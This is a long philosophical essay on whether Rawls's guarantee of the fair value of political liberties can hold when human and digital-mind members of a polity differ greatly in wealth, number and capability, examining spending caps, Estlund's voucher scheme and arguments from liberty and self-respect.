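# The fair value of political liberties when humans and digital minds differ vastly in wealth and capability

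## Formal political rights, their fair value, and digital minds

Citizens of a democracy hold the same political liberties, which are the legal rights to vote, stand for office, speak and organise. The philosopher John Rawls thought these liberties must also be worth roughly the same to everyone, rich or poor, so that each citizen has a fair chance to hold office and influence government decisions. He called this the fair value of the political liberties. Rawls was writing about human citizens, and his requirement looks much harder to meet if some members of the polity (those with a right to take part in its decisions as equals) are digital minds. These are minds that run on computer hardware and have interests or agency that could support a claim to membership.

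Suppose that a human and a digital mind live under the same town council. The human is a bus driver with $5,000 in savings. The digital mind has $20 million and can write speeches, study the electoral roll, answer voters' letters and plan an advertising campaign within a working day. Each has one vote and may stand for the council, publish a pamphlet or start a party. Their formal political liberties are equal, but we would not expect them to have equal influence over the next election.

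Rawls would describe the case by distinguishing a liberty from its worth. For him, people have a liberty when the law entitles them to do certain things if they wish and forbids others to interfere. Its worth is how useful it is to the person who has it. Poverty and ignorance reduce a liberty's worth without removing the liberty, so the bus driver has lost some of the worth of a liberty but not the liberty itself. Rawls tolerates such differences in worth for most liberties, provided that the inequality behind them leaves the worst-off with more than they would otherwise have. He makes an exception for the political liberties, partly because there is limited room in political life and people with greater means can crowd out the rest.

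### Wealth, number and capability

The digital mind in the example has more money and more political skill than the bus driver, and it could gain a further advantage by copying itself. Wealth, number and capability need separate treatment because a remedy for one may not address the others. For example, a cap on campaign spending would not make the digital mind less persuasive.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains why the gaps might be so wide. It is mainly about welfare, particularly how much a digital mind could gain from a given amount of resources, but several of the same facts also matter for politics.

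The most obvious difference is that digital minds can be copied exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run them, and manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as its output covers its cost. A digital population could therefore grow as much within part of one human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. A copy is also mature from the start, whereas a human takes nine months to gestate and many more years to reach voting age. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would give digital minds political control once they formed an enormous supermajority, including control over property law and transfer payments. Greater numbers are an unusual advantage because they work through the formal liberties themselves. A billionaire still casts only one vote, while a mind with a million copies might cast a million unless the polity adopts some rule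 for counting copies. Even copies without votes could canvass door to door or write to newspapers.

On capability, Shulman and Bostrom start from the fact that computer chips cycle millions of times faster than human neurons fire. They infer that a digital mind with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than a human, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, a digital mind would have about 82 years of thinking time during a thirty-day election campaign. I would not rely on the exact multiple, because the time a mind takes to finish a thought depends on how many operations the thought requires as well as on the chip's clock speed. But even a far smaller multiple would be a large advantage in a campaign.

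Wealth is the least certain of the three. A digital mind needs no housing, food or medicine, and Shulman and Bostrom give the example of an energy budget that could sustain either one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year. A digital mind on a human salary could therefore save nearly all of it. But they also give a reason to doubt that it would keep that salary. If producers keep making digital minds until wages fall to the cost of running one more, pay will fall towards what a digital mind needs to subsist, which may be too little for a human to live on. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad 2025) adds that advanced AI systems would take vastly more computing power to develop than to run, so their creators could profit by selling cheap labour at scale. In that world, the typical digital mind is poor and its owner is rich. The $20 million in the example would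 have to come from something other than ordinary wages, such as capital or a scarce skill that nobody else had the right to copy. Whether digital minds become wealthy therefore depends a good deal on what the law lets them own.

Digital minds can also convert these advantages into one another more easily than humans can. Running faster requires more hardware, and the increase may be close to proportional until speeds are well above the human level. A digital mind with money to spend on hardware could therefore choose between running faster and running more copies. A human millionaire can hire campaign staff, but has to find willing people and can't be sure they will stay loyal. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, observe that copying an AI with suitable goals would produce a population of agents with identical motives. They suggest that institutions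 based on the assumption that people coordinate poorly, including campaign finance laws, may need revision.

In the same work, Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose, without arguing for it at length, that freedom of speech would need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws may restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations. The comparison treats great ability as the same sort of problem as great wealth. That is a substantial claim, because most people who object to a rich person buying an election do not object to a candidate winning one by speaking well.

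### Whether a digital mind could be a member

If digital minds were only tools, they would have no liberties whose fair value could be in question, and any political influence they produced would belong to the people using them. The full problem arises only if digital minds are members, which some philosophers think they could be. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) argues that AI development is likely to produce systems whose personhood is debatable, and that they might arrive soon. One could reasonably regard such systems as persons with the same moral standing as humans, but could also reasonably regard them as falling far short of that standing.

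Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) make a more direct argument in *Artificial Persons*. They begin with Rawls's view that having two "moral powers" to a minimum degree is necessary and sufficient for full and equal membership. The first is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and want to act on them for their own sake. The second is the capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form an idea of a worthwhile life, pursue it and revise it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so an AI system with no inner life could in principle have both and would then be a person in Rawls's sense.

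The most obvious objection concerns the word "want". Some philosophers think that desiring something is, roughly, being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to come about, so a system without feelings could not desire anything. Others think that being disposed to bring it about is enough. Rawls wanted an account of the person that people with very different philosophies and religions could all accept, so he could not base it on one side of this dispute. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think this reply is right but too easy to rely on alone, so they also examine whether any part of each power depends on experience in some hidden way, and find that none does.

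They then consider four responses.

- *Revise*: add a sentience requirement to Rawls's test, so that it excludes non-sentient systems.
- *Reject*: give up Rawls's test for one that takes a stand on contested questions about the mind.
- *Extend*: admit artificial persons on the same terms as humans.
- *Rethink*: admit them as persons, but work out afresh what members of such a mixed polity owe one another.

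Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object to *Revise* because sentience seems to come in degrees. A sentience requirement would need either an arbitrary cut-off or a ranking of persons by how much they feel. It would also have the state inspect inner lives, when not even humans can prove that they have one. The pair regard *Reject*, which Lazar briefly defended in earlier work, as coherent, but think it gives up too much because it abandons a politics that people of different convictions can all accept. These arguments will most persuade readers who already share Rawls's wish to keep contested doctrines out of politics. Someone who believes that a being matters only if it can suffer may well conclude that this wish is mistaken here, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept that some liberals will remain unpersuaded.

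Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's reasons for preferring *Rethink* to *Extend* matter most for political equality. Artificial persons could split into many duplicates, merge again, restore themselves from a saved copy and survive indefinitely, and it is unclear how many votes such an entity should have. Rawls also assumed that members of a society have roughly similar powers, so that none can dominate the rest. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that this would hold between humans and artificial persons. They draw the consequence for justice in general, but it is a short step to infer that a fair-value guarantee designed for citizens of broadly similar ability, whose main political inequality is money, may not be enough where abilities also differ enormously.

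They do not think present AI systems qualify. In their view, today's language models can reason competently about moral questions but act on their conclusions too inconsistently, and the idea of one pursuing a conception of the good over a whole life is still fanciful. They also do not expect the moral powers to appear by accident. Someone would probably have to design a system to have them, with lasting memory and stable commitments.

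Others oppose both giving AI systems rights and building systems that would deserve them. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued in *The conscious AI is coming* (The Japan Times, 2025) that talk of AI rights and citizenship is a dangerous turn and that developers should build AI "for people, not to be people". His near-term worry is that AI will seem conscious enough to win advocates, whether or not it is conscious. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) demands that AI systems not be granted legal personhood and not be designed so that they deserve it. More than 900 people have signed it, including Suleyman, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice.

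The ban on designing such systems is compatible with much of what Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say, since they also ask whether anyone ought to create artificial persons. The ban on personhood is harder to defend if the design ban fails, because the personhood ban would then apply to beings that, by the declaration's own wording, might deserve better.

### Forecasts and the present position

Estimates of how soon the question might become practical are guesses, though some are careful. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital-minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience and asked participants to count only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median participant gave a 20%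 chance that someone would create one by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. Estimates within it also vary widely. The median for 2040 was about 50% among the 18 digital-minds researchers and 15% among the seven professional forecasters. Seven is a tiny group, but its members forecast for a living, and I would put more weight on the spread than on the headline figure. The survey's definition also differs from the one in *Artificial Persons*. A system could have experiences without a sense of justice, or the reverse, so these are not forecasts of when an AI might meet Rawls's test.

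Participants expected public opinion to lag behind. Caviola and Saad asked them to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to forecast the views of human adults living in countries with digital minds ten years later. The median forecast was that 30% of these adults would favour civil rights for digital minds beyond basic protection from harm, and only a tenth of respondents expected a majority to do so. The median for basic protection was 50%. Fifty participants answered each question. The example of a civil right in the question was self-ownership, and support for a right to vote might well be lower.

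Current law offers digital minds very little. Lawyers distinguish the "fictional" personhood of a corporation, which can own property and sign contracts but cannot vote, from the personhood of a being with fundamental rights of its own. Few have supported giving AI even the fictional kind. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that a range of recent bodies have considered and rejected the idea, and that a 2021 survey of US court decisions found little support among judges for expanding fictional personhood. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that granting AI legal personality today would obscure the questions of accountability and moral status that it is supposed to answer. It also dismisses Saudi Arabia's 2017 grant of citizenship to Sophia, a chatbot with a silicone face, as a publicity stunt. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that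 legislators in 12 US states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI any legal status.

AI systems therefore have no vote and hold no property in their own right. When an AI system drafts a candidate's speeches, the influence belongs to the candidate, and when an AI company lobbies a legislature, the money and the interests are the company's. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* separately demands that AI companies not have undue influence over the rules that govern them.

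## Rawls's case for guaranteeing fair value

In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) included the guarantee of fair value in the first of his two principles of justice. The first principle gives every citizen the same basic liberties, including freedom of thought, liberty of conscience and the political liberties. The second requires fair equality of opportunity for jobs and allows inequalities in income and wealth only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible, which Rawls calls the difference principle. Because the first principle has priority, a government may not let poor citizens' political liberties lose their worth in return for faster growth, even if the growth would make those citizens richer.

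Rawls defines the political liberties as having fair value when citizens "similarly gifted and motivated have roughly an equal chance" of influencing policy and reaching office, whatever their economic and social class. Let p(g, m, w) be the chance of political influence for a citizen with gifts g, motivation m and wealth w. Fair value requires p to stay roughly constant as w changes while g and m stay fixed. It does not limit how much p may rise with g.

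Rawls's definition of fair value compares only citizens who are similarly gifted and motivated. Read literally, it could be satisfied by a society that kept its poor citizens ignorant, since few of them would then be as gifted as the rich. Edmundson (2014), in *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production*, argues that Rawls must have meant the guarantee to apply at two levels. People of different classes should have roughly equal chances of developing political skill and motivation, and people who have them to a similar degree should have roughly equal influence. Edmundson is writing about humans, but the first level matters even more for digital minds, because they can buy ability directly. If a digital mind pays for faster hardware, the ability it gains would count, at least in part, as an advantage of class.

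The guarantee does not oblige anyone to take part in politics. Edmundson says it has a counterfactual component, meaning that citizens who ignore politics would have roughly equal influence if they took it up.

### The limited-space argument

Rawls describes the political process as a public facility. A constitution sets up elections, legislatures and offices to make just and effective laws, and every citizen has an equal claim to use these institutions. This facility has limited space. A council has a fixed number of seats, and a legislature can debate only so many bills in a year.

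Members with greater means can therefore combine and exclude members with less. In Rawls's view, shared convictions and aims are enough for this, without bribery. Thomas (2019), in *Edmundson on Neo-Liberalism*, likewise argues that the wealthy can shape politics to suit their interests without colluding, simply because those interests converge. Edmundson calls the tendency of social and economic advantages to become political ones "the fact of domination".

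Rawls thought nobody could be sure that the difference principle would keep wealth gaps small enough to prevent this. To see why, suppose a town can choose between two economies. In the first, the poorest member earns $20,000 a year and the richest $200,000. In the second, the poorest earns $20,100 and the richest $200 million. The difference principle favours the second economy because the poorest member earns $100 more, regardless of the size of the gap. Very productive digital minds could make such choices common, because a small part of what they produced might raise every human income while they or their owners kept the rest. Critics have objected that the difference principle puts no limit on relative inequality. Rawls replied that it operates alongside prior requirements that limit the gap, including fair value.

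The last step in Rawls's argument links fair value to just laws. He derives his principles from the original position, an imaginary choice in which people agree on rules for their society without knowing their own class, talents or values. Guaranteeing fair value is meant to reproduce the fairness of that choice in real politics. He argues that a political process open to everyone on roughly equal terms is more likely to produce just legislation, and that without fair value a society is unlikely to establish or maintain just institutions.

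This step is weaker than the others. Queralt and González-Ricoy object in *The ballot and the wallet* that citizens with equal influence can use it to pass unjust laws, and that the link between equal influence and just laws is a matter for social science. They also note Rawls's concession that John Stuart Mill's proposal to give better-educated citizens extra votes might be perfectly just if it protected everyone's basic liberties better overall. This concession matters for digital minds because, if they made better laws than humans, an argument based only on good legislation would favour giving them more influence.

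Rawls also never clearly explained how people in the original position would arrive at the guarantee. Edmundson (2020), in *What is the Argument for the Fair Value of Political Liberty?*, supplies this reasoning by having them choose directly between Rawls's theory and an otherwise identical rival without the guarantee. This comparison isolates the guarantee, because people could have excellent reasons to insist on a right to vote without caring whether it is worth the same to everyone. Thomas, responding to an earlier version of the argument, describes a liberalism that drops the guarantee for the sake of prosperity as reckless or negligent. The wealthy can predictably use their influence to protect their own assets, so the promised prosperity may never reach the people who gave up political equality for it.

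### Why only the political liberties

Rawls gives the political liberties special treatment because their usefulness depends far more than that of the other liberties on a person's place in the distribution of wealth. He does not think they are more valuable than the others. Most citizens of a large modern state will care more about their religion, work or family than about politics, and he regards a life devoted to politics as just one conception of a good life among many.

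Queralt and González-Ricoy illustrate this with a pilgrimage. A rich believer's freedom to go does not become more valuable when poor believers cannot afford the trip, whereas rich citizens gain political influence when poor citizens lose it.

Rawls also argues against guaranteeing the fair value of every basic liberty. If the guarantee required an equal share of all income and wealth, it would be irrational, because it would rule out inequalities that make an economy work better for everyone. If it meant a fixed bundle of resources for each citizen, it would be superfluous, because the difference principle already provides for this. If it meant giving people whatever their deepest commitments required, it would be divisive. The state would have to pay for some citizens' cathedrals and pilgrimages while giving little to those whose faith was cheaper to practise, and Rawls expected that to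 cause religious conflict.

Other liberties may be competitive too. Layman (2016), in *The Fair Value of Economic Liberty*, accepts the philosopher John Tomasi's view that owning a business is a basic liberty, and argues that it would then need a fair-value guarantee, with heavy taxation and redistribution to pay for it. Rawls avoids this conclusion because he does not count owning productive property as a basic liberty. His case for guaranteeing fair value only for political liberties therefore depends both on which liberties he counts as basic and on which are competitive.

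### The argument from self-respect

Rawls also defended the guarantee on the ground of self-respect, an argument that does not depend on the guarantee producing better laws. He defined self-respect as a person's secure sense that their aims are worth pursuing and confidence in their ability to pursue them. He thought that people in the original position would avoid almost any social arrangement that undermined it, but he said little about why political liberties of unequal worth would do so. In the 1981 lecture he admitted that his earlier discussion of self-respect, in *A Theory of Justice*, should have mentioned fair value.

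Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Completing Rawls's Arguments for Equal Political Liberty and its Fair Value*, supplies the missing step in Rawls's argument by considering what a society could have done instead. Suppose private donors pay for election campaigns, so rich citizens' views of justice shape the law much more than poor citizens' views do. If the society keeps private financing even though public financing is feasible and would make influence more equal, it implies that poor citizens' judgement is worth less than rich citizens'.

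Political outcomes can also give the poor reason to conclude that their interests count for less. In Krishnamurthy's example, the poor live mostly in one province, which gets the country's rubbish dumps and less money for its schools and roads. Krishnamurthy concedes that the complaint about interests would no longer apply if rule by the rich happened to advance everyone's interests equally, but the complaint about judgement would remain. The complaint about judgement would also apply to a wealthy digital mind that dominated politics, even if it governed kindly.

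Queralt and González-Ricoy agree with much of this but think it leaves out how citizens relate to one another. In their account, citizens owe each other the respect of taking one another's aims seriously and offering reasons for the policies they support. When rich citizens can get their way without persuading poor ones, they have less incentive to do either. Their duty to justify themselves seems just as binding when they have nothing to gain by it, but a system that removes the need to persuade still leaves poor citizens dependent on the goodwill of the rich.

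The philosophers Steven Wall and Jason Brennan raise a different objection, that unequal influence is insulting only because people happen to see it that way, so the insult would disappear if attitudes changed. Queralt and González-Ricoy accept that the message unequal influence conveys depends on attitudes, but deny that the subordination it involves does. Whatever people's attitudes, political power reaches into nearly every part of life, overrides the rules of families and workplaces, may use physical force, and is very hard to escape. For example, whoever controls the law can ban another person's church or union.

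This argument is stronger against inequalities of wealth than against inequalities of ability. Queralt and González-Ricoy see nothing wrong in losing because opponents have persuaded a majority. Krishnamurthy thinks that someone who keeps losing for lack of charisma is unlucky, and that society could do little about it without interfering too much. A digital mind that won every debate by giving better reasons would not obviously be subordinating anyone.

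Rawls claimed that guaranteeing the fair value of political liberties would strengthen citizens' sense of justice and so make society more stable. Krishnamurthy (2012), in *Reconceiving Rawls's Arguments for Equal Political Liberty and its Fair Value*, finds that Rawls's argument for this depends entirely on his other arguments, and offers an independent one based on ownership. Citizens who help make a decision put their own judgement into it, so they can properly regard it as partly theirs and will obey it willingly. This would justify giving everyone some influence, but it is less clear that it justifies equal influence. Krishnamurthy imagines an assembly of men that must consult women and answer their objections, and thinks it obvious that women would feel more ownership if they had an equal say. That may well be true, but it is harder to believe that willing obedience would weaken noticeably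 because one member had slightly more influence than another.

Cass (2020) shares Rawls's conclusion but is not convinced by these repairs. In *The Priority of Liberty*, Cass argues that neither the moral powers nor self-respect can justify giving the full set of basic liberties, including their fair value component, priority over everything else. Cass would instead base that priority on social equality, the ideal of people relating to each other as equals.

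### Three conditions for regulating political speech

Laws that protect fair value will often limit what people may spend on political speech, and freedom of political speech is itself a basic liberty. Rawls deals with the conflict by distinguishing restriction from regulation. A meeting needs rules of order, since not everyone can speak at once, and such rules do not forbid anyone to defend any doctrine. He thinks contribution limits, spending limits and public funding can work in the same way if they meet three conditions:

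- *Content.* The rules place no restriction on what people may say, and favour no political doctrine over another.
- *Burden.* They impose no undue burden on any political group, and affect all groups equitably.
- *Design.* They are rationally designed to achieve fair value.

Rawls judges whether a burden is undue by the purpose of the rules. A ban on large donations does not unduly burden the rich, because fair value may require it. But a ban on political speech in certain public places might unduly burden poor groups that cannot afford other ways to be heard. He does not require lawmakers to find the least restrictive effective rule, because nobody could know which rule that was. A rule becomes unreasonable only when an equally effective and considerably less restrictive alternative is known and available.

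Rawls used this account to criticise *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down several limits on campaign spending. He found the decision "profoundly dismaying". The Court had called the idea of limiting some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment", which protects free speech. Rawls objected that none of the precedents it cited had dealt with fair value. He also thought the Court concentrated too much on corruption, because the rich can control elections without dishonesty. The decision also fitted badly with the Court's own voting-rights cases, such as *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), in which the Court had said that each citizen must have "an equally effective voice" in electing state legislators.

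Rawls compared *Buckley* with *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours in the name of freedom of contract. He feared that the *Buckley* Court was treating the outcome of political rivalry between unequals as fair, just as the *Lochner* Court had treated the outcome of bargaining between unequals. Rawls would accept either outcome only if the background conditions were just.

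Rawls's comparison of *Buckley* to *Lochner* is imperfect even on his own view. He regards political speech, but not freedom of contract, as a basic liberty, so a spending limit needs a much weightier justification than a limit on working hours. He can offer one because the first principle also guarantees fair value, but someone who rejects that guarantee has no reason to see *Buckley* as another *Lochner*. He also defended the limits that the Court struck down only as permissible attempts, and wrote that they would "quite possibly have been ineffective".

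### Limited space and cheap publishing

When Rawls was writing, political speech on any scale needed a printing press, a broadcaster or a hall. Publishing now costs almost nothing, but much of the scarcity that his argument relies on remains. A council still has a fixed number of seats, and a councillor can still meet only so many people in a week.

Readers' time is limited as well. Suppose a voter has time to read 20 political messages a week and picks them at random from 100 in circulation. Each message has a one-in-five chance of being read by that voter. If a digital mind adds 900 messages, the chance for each of the original 100 falls to one in fifty. The original messages lose nine-tenths of their expected audience, even though nobody has silenced the people who wrote them and publishing is still free.

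Real voters follow people they trust and use services that filter and rank what they see, rather than choosing messages at random. This may keep a well-known local voice from being crowded out. Whether ranking helps fair value depends on whether members can buy a better position. Digital minds could also make attention less scarce. A digital official who thinks quickly could answer every letter, and digital voters might read all 1,000 messages. The bottleneck would then be the attention of human voters.

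Layman points out that fair value does not presuppose a fixed amount of influence, since the problem is that some people have much less because others have more. The argument can therefore hold even if total influence grows, but cheap publishing changes which remedies could work. The 900 messages in the example came from speed or from copies and might have cost very little, so a limit on campaign spending would barely reduce them.

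### How equal is "roughly equal"?

Rawls never quantifies how equal the worth of the political liberties must be. He says it must be "approximately equal, or at least sufficiently equal", which conflates two different standards. Approximate equality limits the gap between members, while sufficiency might require only that everyone have a decent chance, even if some have a much better one.

Rawls's definition requires approximately equal chances but doesn't specify how to measure equality. Suppose two equally able and determined candidates, one poor and one rich, have a 1% and a 2% chance of winning a council seat. The rich candidate's chance is double, but the difference is only one percentage point. In another town the chances are 40% and 50%, so the ratio is only 1.25 but the difference is ten points. Which town is more equal depends on whether we compare ratios or differences.

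Edmundson argues that fair value can have the standing of a constitutional requirement only if political influence can be measured objectively. Otherwise, parties will also dispute whether a society meets the requirement. But influence would be hard to measure because the guarantee covers people who could take part but choose not to, and their influence leaves no record.

The guarantee is meant to stop wealthier people from controlling legislation to their own advantage. One workable reading is therefore that a gap is too large if it lets members of one class regularly get their way against others who are just as able and motivated. Small differences between individuals would matter little, but a modest advantage shared by thousands of people with the same interests could matter. The test would still need comparable people, and a digital mind much more capable than any human might have no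 equally capable but poorer counterpart.

### A spending cap in a mixed electorate

Suppose the median member of an electorate has $50,000 and one digital mind has $500 million, 10,000 times as much. The law limits everyone to $1,000 of campaign spending per election. Assume that without this limit, each member would spend 1% of their wealth.

| Member | Wealth | Spending without a cap | Spending with the cap | Share of wealth needed to reach the cap |
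|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor human | $5,000 | $50 | $50 | 20% |
| Median member | $50,000 | $500 | $500 | 2% |
| Digital mind | $500 million | $5 million | $1,000 | 0.0002% |

The cap reduces the digital mind's advantage over the median member from 10,000:1 to 2:1, and its advantage over the poor human from 100,000:1 to 20:1. Lowering the cap to $50 would equalise all three, but a citizen could hardly print leaflets with that amount.

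The $1,000 cap meets the content condition because it is the same whatever message members spend the money on. It may still affect some views more than others. If only the digital mind wants the town to build a data centre, that cause loses nearly all its funding. But the digital mind remains free to argue for it, and Rawls's condition, which forbids favouring a doctrine, does not rule out every unequal effect.

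Rawls's remarks about large donations suggest that the digital mind cannot complain that losing the use of its millions is an undue burden. It is harder to decide whether the cap should cover computing costs, because a human can talk to neighbours for free, whereas a digital mind must pay for hardware to think or speak at all. If computing counts as campaign spending, a poor digital mind could use up its allowance just by taking part, but exempting all computing would let the rich digital mind buy as much campaigning time as it likes. A fair rule might exempt a basic amount of computing for every digital member and count the rest.

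The cap is most open to objection on its design. It narrows the gap in spending, and to that extent it is rational. But if each copy of the digital mind had its own allowance, 10,000 copies could together spend $10 million, twice what the original would have spent without a cap. The cap would then need a rule about copies to be well designed. It would also be unreasonable if an alternative, such as public funding, could achieve as much with considerably less restriction.

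Now suppose the $1,000 cap applies only to digital minds. In practice, restricting this type of speaker would be hard to separate from restricting a doctrine, although the cap mentions no doctrine and so may seem to satisfy the content condition. If the main election issue were the rights of digital minds, the law would limit spending by those with the most at stake on one side, while their human opponents could spend without limit.

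The digital-only cap clearly imposes an unfair burden, since it would apply to a digital mind with $5,000 but not to a human with $500 million. It also serves the guarantee's purpose poorly, because fair value concerns advantages of economic and social class, and the cap ignores human wealth. If digital minds are members of the polity, the self-respect argument also counts against the cap, because choosing it when a uniform cap was available would mark them as inferior.

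The best defence of a cap on digital minds alone comes from the design condition. If no human in the electorate were rich, this cap would remove the same $5 million of spending as a uniform cap and restrict fewer members. But the uniform cap would barely restrict those humans, because few of them would have spent $1,000 anyway, and it would still work if one of them became rich.

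## The case for equal rights without equal influence

A spending cap that applies to everyone still stops some people from paying to say something lawful. Partly for that reason, some philosophers and lawyers think a state has done enough for political equality once everyone has the same vote and the same freedom of speech. Others want more, but not equal influence. Their arguments variously appeal to the rights of speakers, the quality of political decisions, and the idea that people need enough of a say but not an equal one. All of them were writing about humans, so applying their arguments to digital minds is an inference.

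### The liberty argument

People with the same right to speak will not have the same influence. McGinnis (2016), in *Neutral Principles*, attributes this to differences in endowment, position and inclination. A few people are articulate, some are rich or famous, some work in the media or universities, and some care intensely about a single cause. The liberty view holds that we should expect unequal influence when people use the same freedom in different ways, and that the state would wrong some of them by evening it out.

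A limit on political spending wrongs the person who wants to speak. *Democracy, Paternalism, and Campaign Finance*, which goes on to defend some spending limits, gives the example of a citizen who wants to criticise a president's health-care plan. The citizen can talk to friends or shout in a park, but reaching a larger audience means paying for something like a pamphlet. A spending limit therefore restricts speech even if it mentions only money. The citizen's complaint does not depend on the pamphlet being right, or even useful, so it would still stand if the limit were proven to have improved public debate.

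A digital mind that was a member could make the same complaint more convincingly than a company could. Shareholders usually invest to make money, disagree with one another about politics, and rely on managers who must put shareholders' financial interests first, so a company's political advertisements seldom express its shareholders' convictions. A digital mind, by contrast, could campaign for its own beliefs.

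Limits may also insult listeners. Muller, in *Speech Equality's Crushing Weight*, asks what the danger is in a billionaire speaking loudly, since the whole point of speech is to persuade. US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia objected that citizens are "neither sheep nor fools" and can take account of who is paying for a message. *Democracy, Paternalism, and Campaign Finance* replies that a government can trust people to weigh reasons and still worry about messages that influence them in other ways, as subliminal advertising would. It defends limits only on advertisements that appear shortly before an election and mainly concern candidates rather than issues. This reply would not justify limiting a digital mind that persuaded voters with good arguments.

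Another worry is that politicians have a stake in the campaign spending rules they write. Suppose that in a town of 100,000 voters, 80,000 know the sitting councillor and 10,000 know the challenger. Leaflets cost $1 each. If the council caps spending at $20,000, the challenger can become known to at most 30,000 voters, while the councillor is ahead without spending anything. The cap applies equally to both candidates but protects the councillor who voted for it. In a polity of humans and digital minds, a human legislature could count so much of a digital mind's computing as campaign spending that the mind could hardly speak. But politicians also decide whether to leave spending unlimited, and those who owed their seats to a rich digital mind would gladly do so. The worry is therefore more a reason to stop sitting politicians from setting the cap than a reason to have no cap.

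An essay in Law & Liberty holds that only a truly grave threat to democracy could justify stifling political discourse. That standard is plausible for a spending cap so low that people cannot print leaflets, but less so for a cap of several million dollars, because a speaker's interest in being heard does not grow with every dollar. For example, a digital mind that has put its case to every voter ten times loses little if the law prevents an eleventh.

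Much of the appeal of McGinnis's picture may also come from the fact that different people hold different advantages. For example, rich people are often dull speakers, and few professors are rich. A digital mind might be rich, articulate, famous and tireless at once, and then nobody else's advantages would offset its own. This should concern someone who accepts unequal influence because it tends to balance out, though it won't persuade someone who thinks capping speech is wrong in itself.

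### Estlund's argument from quality

Estlund (2000), in *Political Quality*, rejects equal influence because he wants political decisions to be just and thinks more discussion tends to make them so. His argument does not rely on a right to speak or to spend. He opposes the demand that wealth and social rank make no difference to political influence. He does not object to the extra influence people gain by offering good reasons, and he thinks no democratic theorist does.

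Estlund begins by asking why Rawls's difference principle lets some people have more wealth than others if this benefits the worst-off, while Rawls makes no such exception for the worth of the political liberties. Some philosophers answer that influence is competitive, so one person can gain it only if another loses it. Estlund replies that the same would be true of wealth if we measured it as a share of the total. He therefore distinguishes a person's *input*, the absolute amount they put into politics, from their *influence*, their share of everyone's input. If all citizens wrote twice as many letters to their representatives, everyone's input would rise but nobody's influence would change. For simplicity, Estlund measures input in money.

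Input matters because people learn from it. Estlund compares a debate where one side gets sixty minutes and the other fifty with one where each side gets two. The short debate is more equal, but a listener would probably learn much more from the long one.

From this he builds a political counterpart to the difference principle. He assumes that decisions improve when people share a given amount of input more equally, and when total input grows without becoming less equal. He also concedes a lot to egalitarians by assuming that greater inequality always does more harm than good unless those with less input gain some too. It follows that an unequal arrangement can produce better decisions than strict equality only if it gives everyone more input. Even then, the harm from the inequality may outweigh the benefit of the extra input.

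The parallel with Rawls is not exact. Rawls treats equality as a moral value that limits the pursuit of wealth, whereas Estlund counts inequality against an arrangement because it damages decisions, since people who can slant the system in their favour often will, sometimes without realising it. He also forbids any justification that ranks citizens by wisdom, because reasonable citizens could reject the ranking. A digital mind therefore could not use his argument to claim extra influence for understanding economics better than humans do.

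This restriction helps Estlund answer the charge, central to the argument from self-respect, that unequal influence demeans those with less. He questions whether an arrangement insults anyone if it gives everyone more input and doesn't assume that some people are wiser than others. His reply works only where equality would leave everyone with less input.

### Vouchers, equal and unequal

An egalitarian will ask why people should not share the extra input equally. Estlund answers that some of it would then never appear, because people who will pay to promote their own views may not pay to promote everyone's. His main example is the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's plan to give each voter a voucher worth perhaps $10 to spend on political campaigns and to ban ordinary private contributions. Ackerman worried that making influence more equal could reduce debate, but argued that his vouchers would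 raise total spending. Estlund does not dispute this, but points out that even a public-spirited electorate has other uses for its taxes, so there is a limit to how large an equal voucher it should fund. He asks whether the law should forbid all spending above that limit.

In Estlund's alternative, a city has 200,000 voters and the highest equal amount is $5 each. Voters may also buy vouchers worth $50 to a campaign. The first costs $50 and each further one costs 75% more than the last, so the fifth costs about $469. The surcharges pay for a free voucher for everyone who buys none. Estlund assumes that 1% of voters buy one voucher, 1% buy two, and so on up to five. The free voucher is then worth about $14, and total input is more than five times what it was without vouchers.

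If a digital mind with $20 million joins and there is no limit on how many vouchers it can buy, it can afford 22 at Estlund's prices, for $14.8 million. The table assumes that it buys all 22 and that everyone else behaves as before.

| Arrangement | Smallest input | Largest input | Total input | Share from the 95% who give least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal $5 only | $5 | $5 | $1.0 million | 95% |
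| Estlund's vouchers | $19 | $255 | $5.1 million | 70% |
| The same, with the digital mind | $97 | $1,105 | $19.9 million | 92% |

The scheme works surprisingly well with one very rich member. Nearly all the digital mind's money goes to other voters, and the ratio of the largest input to the smallest falls slightly, from about 13:1 to 11:1. Probably no one would pay $14.8 million for $1,100 of campaigning, but a mind that refused would not dominate the election through vouchers either.

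The digital mind could defeat the scheme by copying itself. If 10,000 copies each counted as a voter, each could buy a first voucher at face value, and together they would put $500,000 behind their candidate without adding anything to the subsidy. The digital mind could also avoid vouchers by spending its millions on hardware to write to voters itself.

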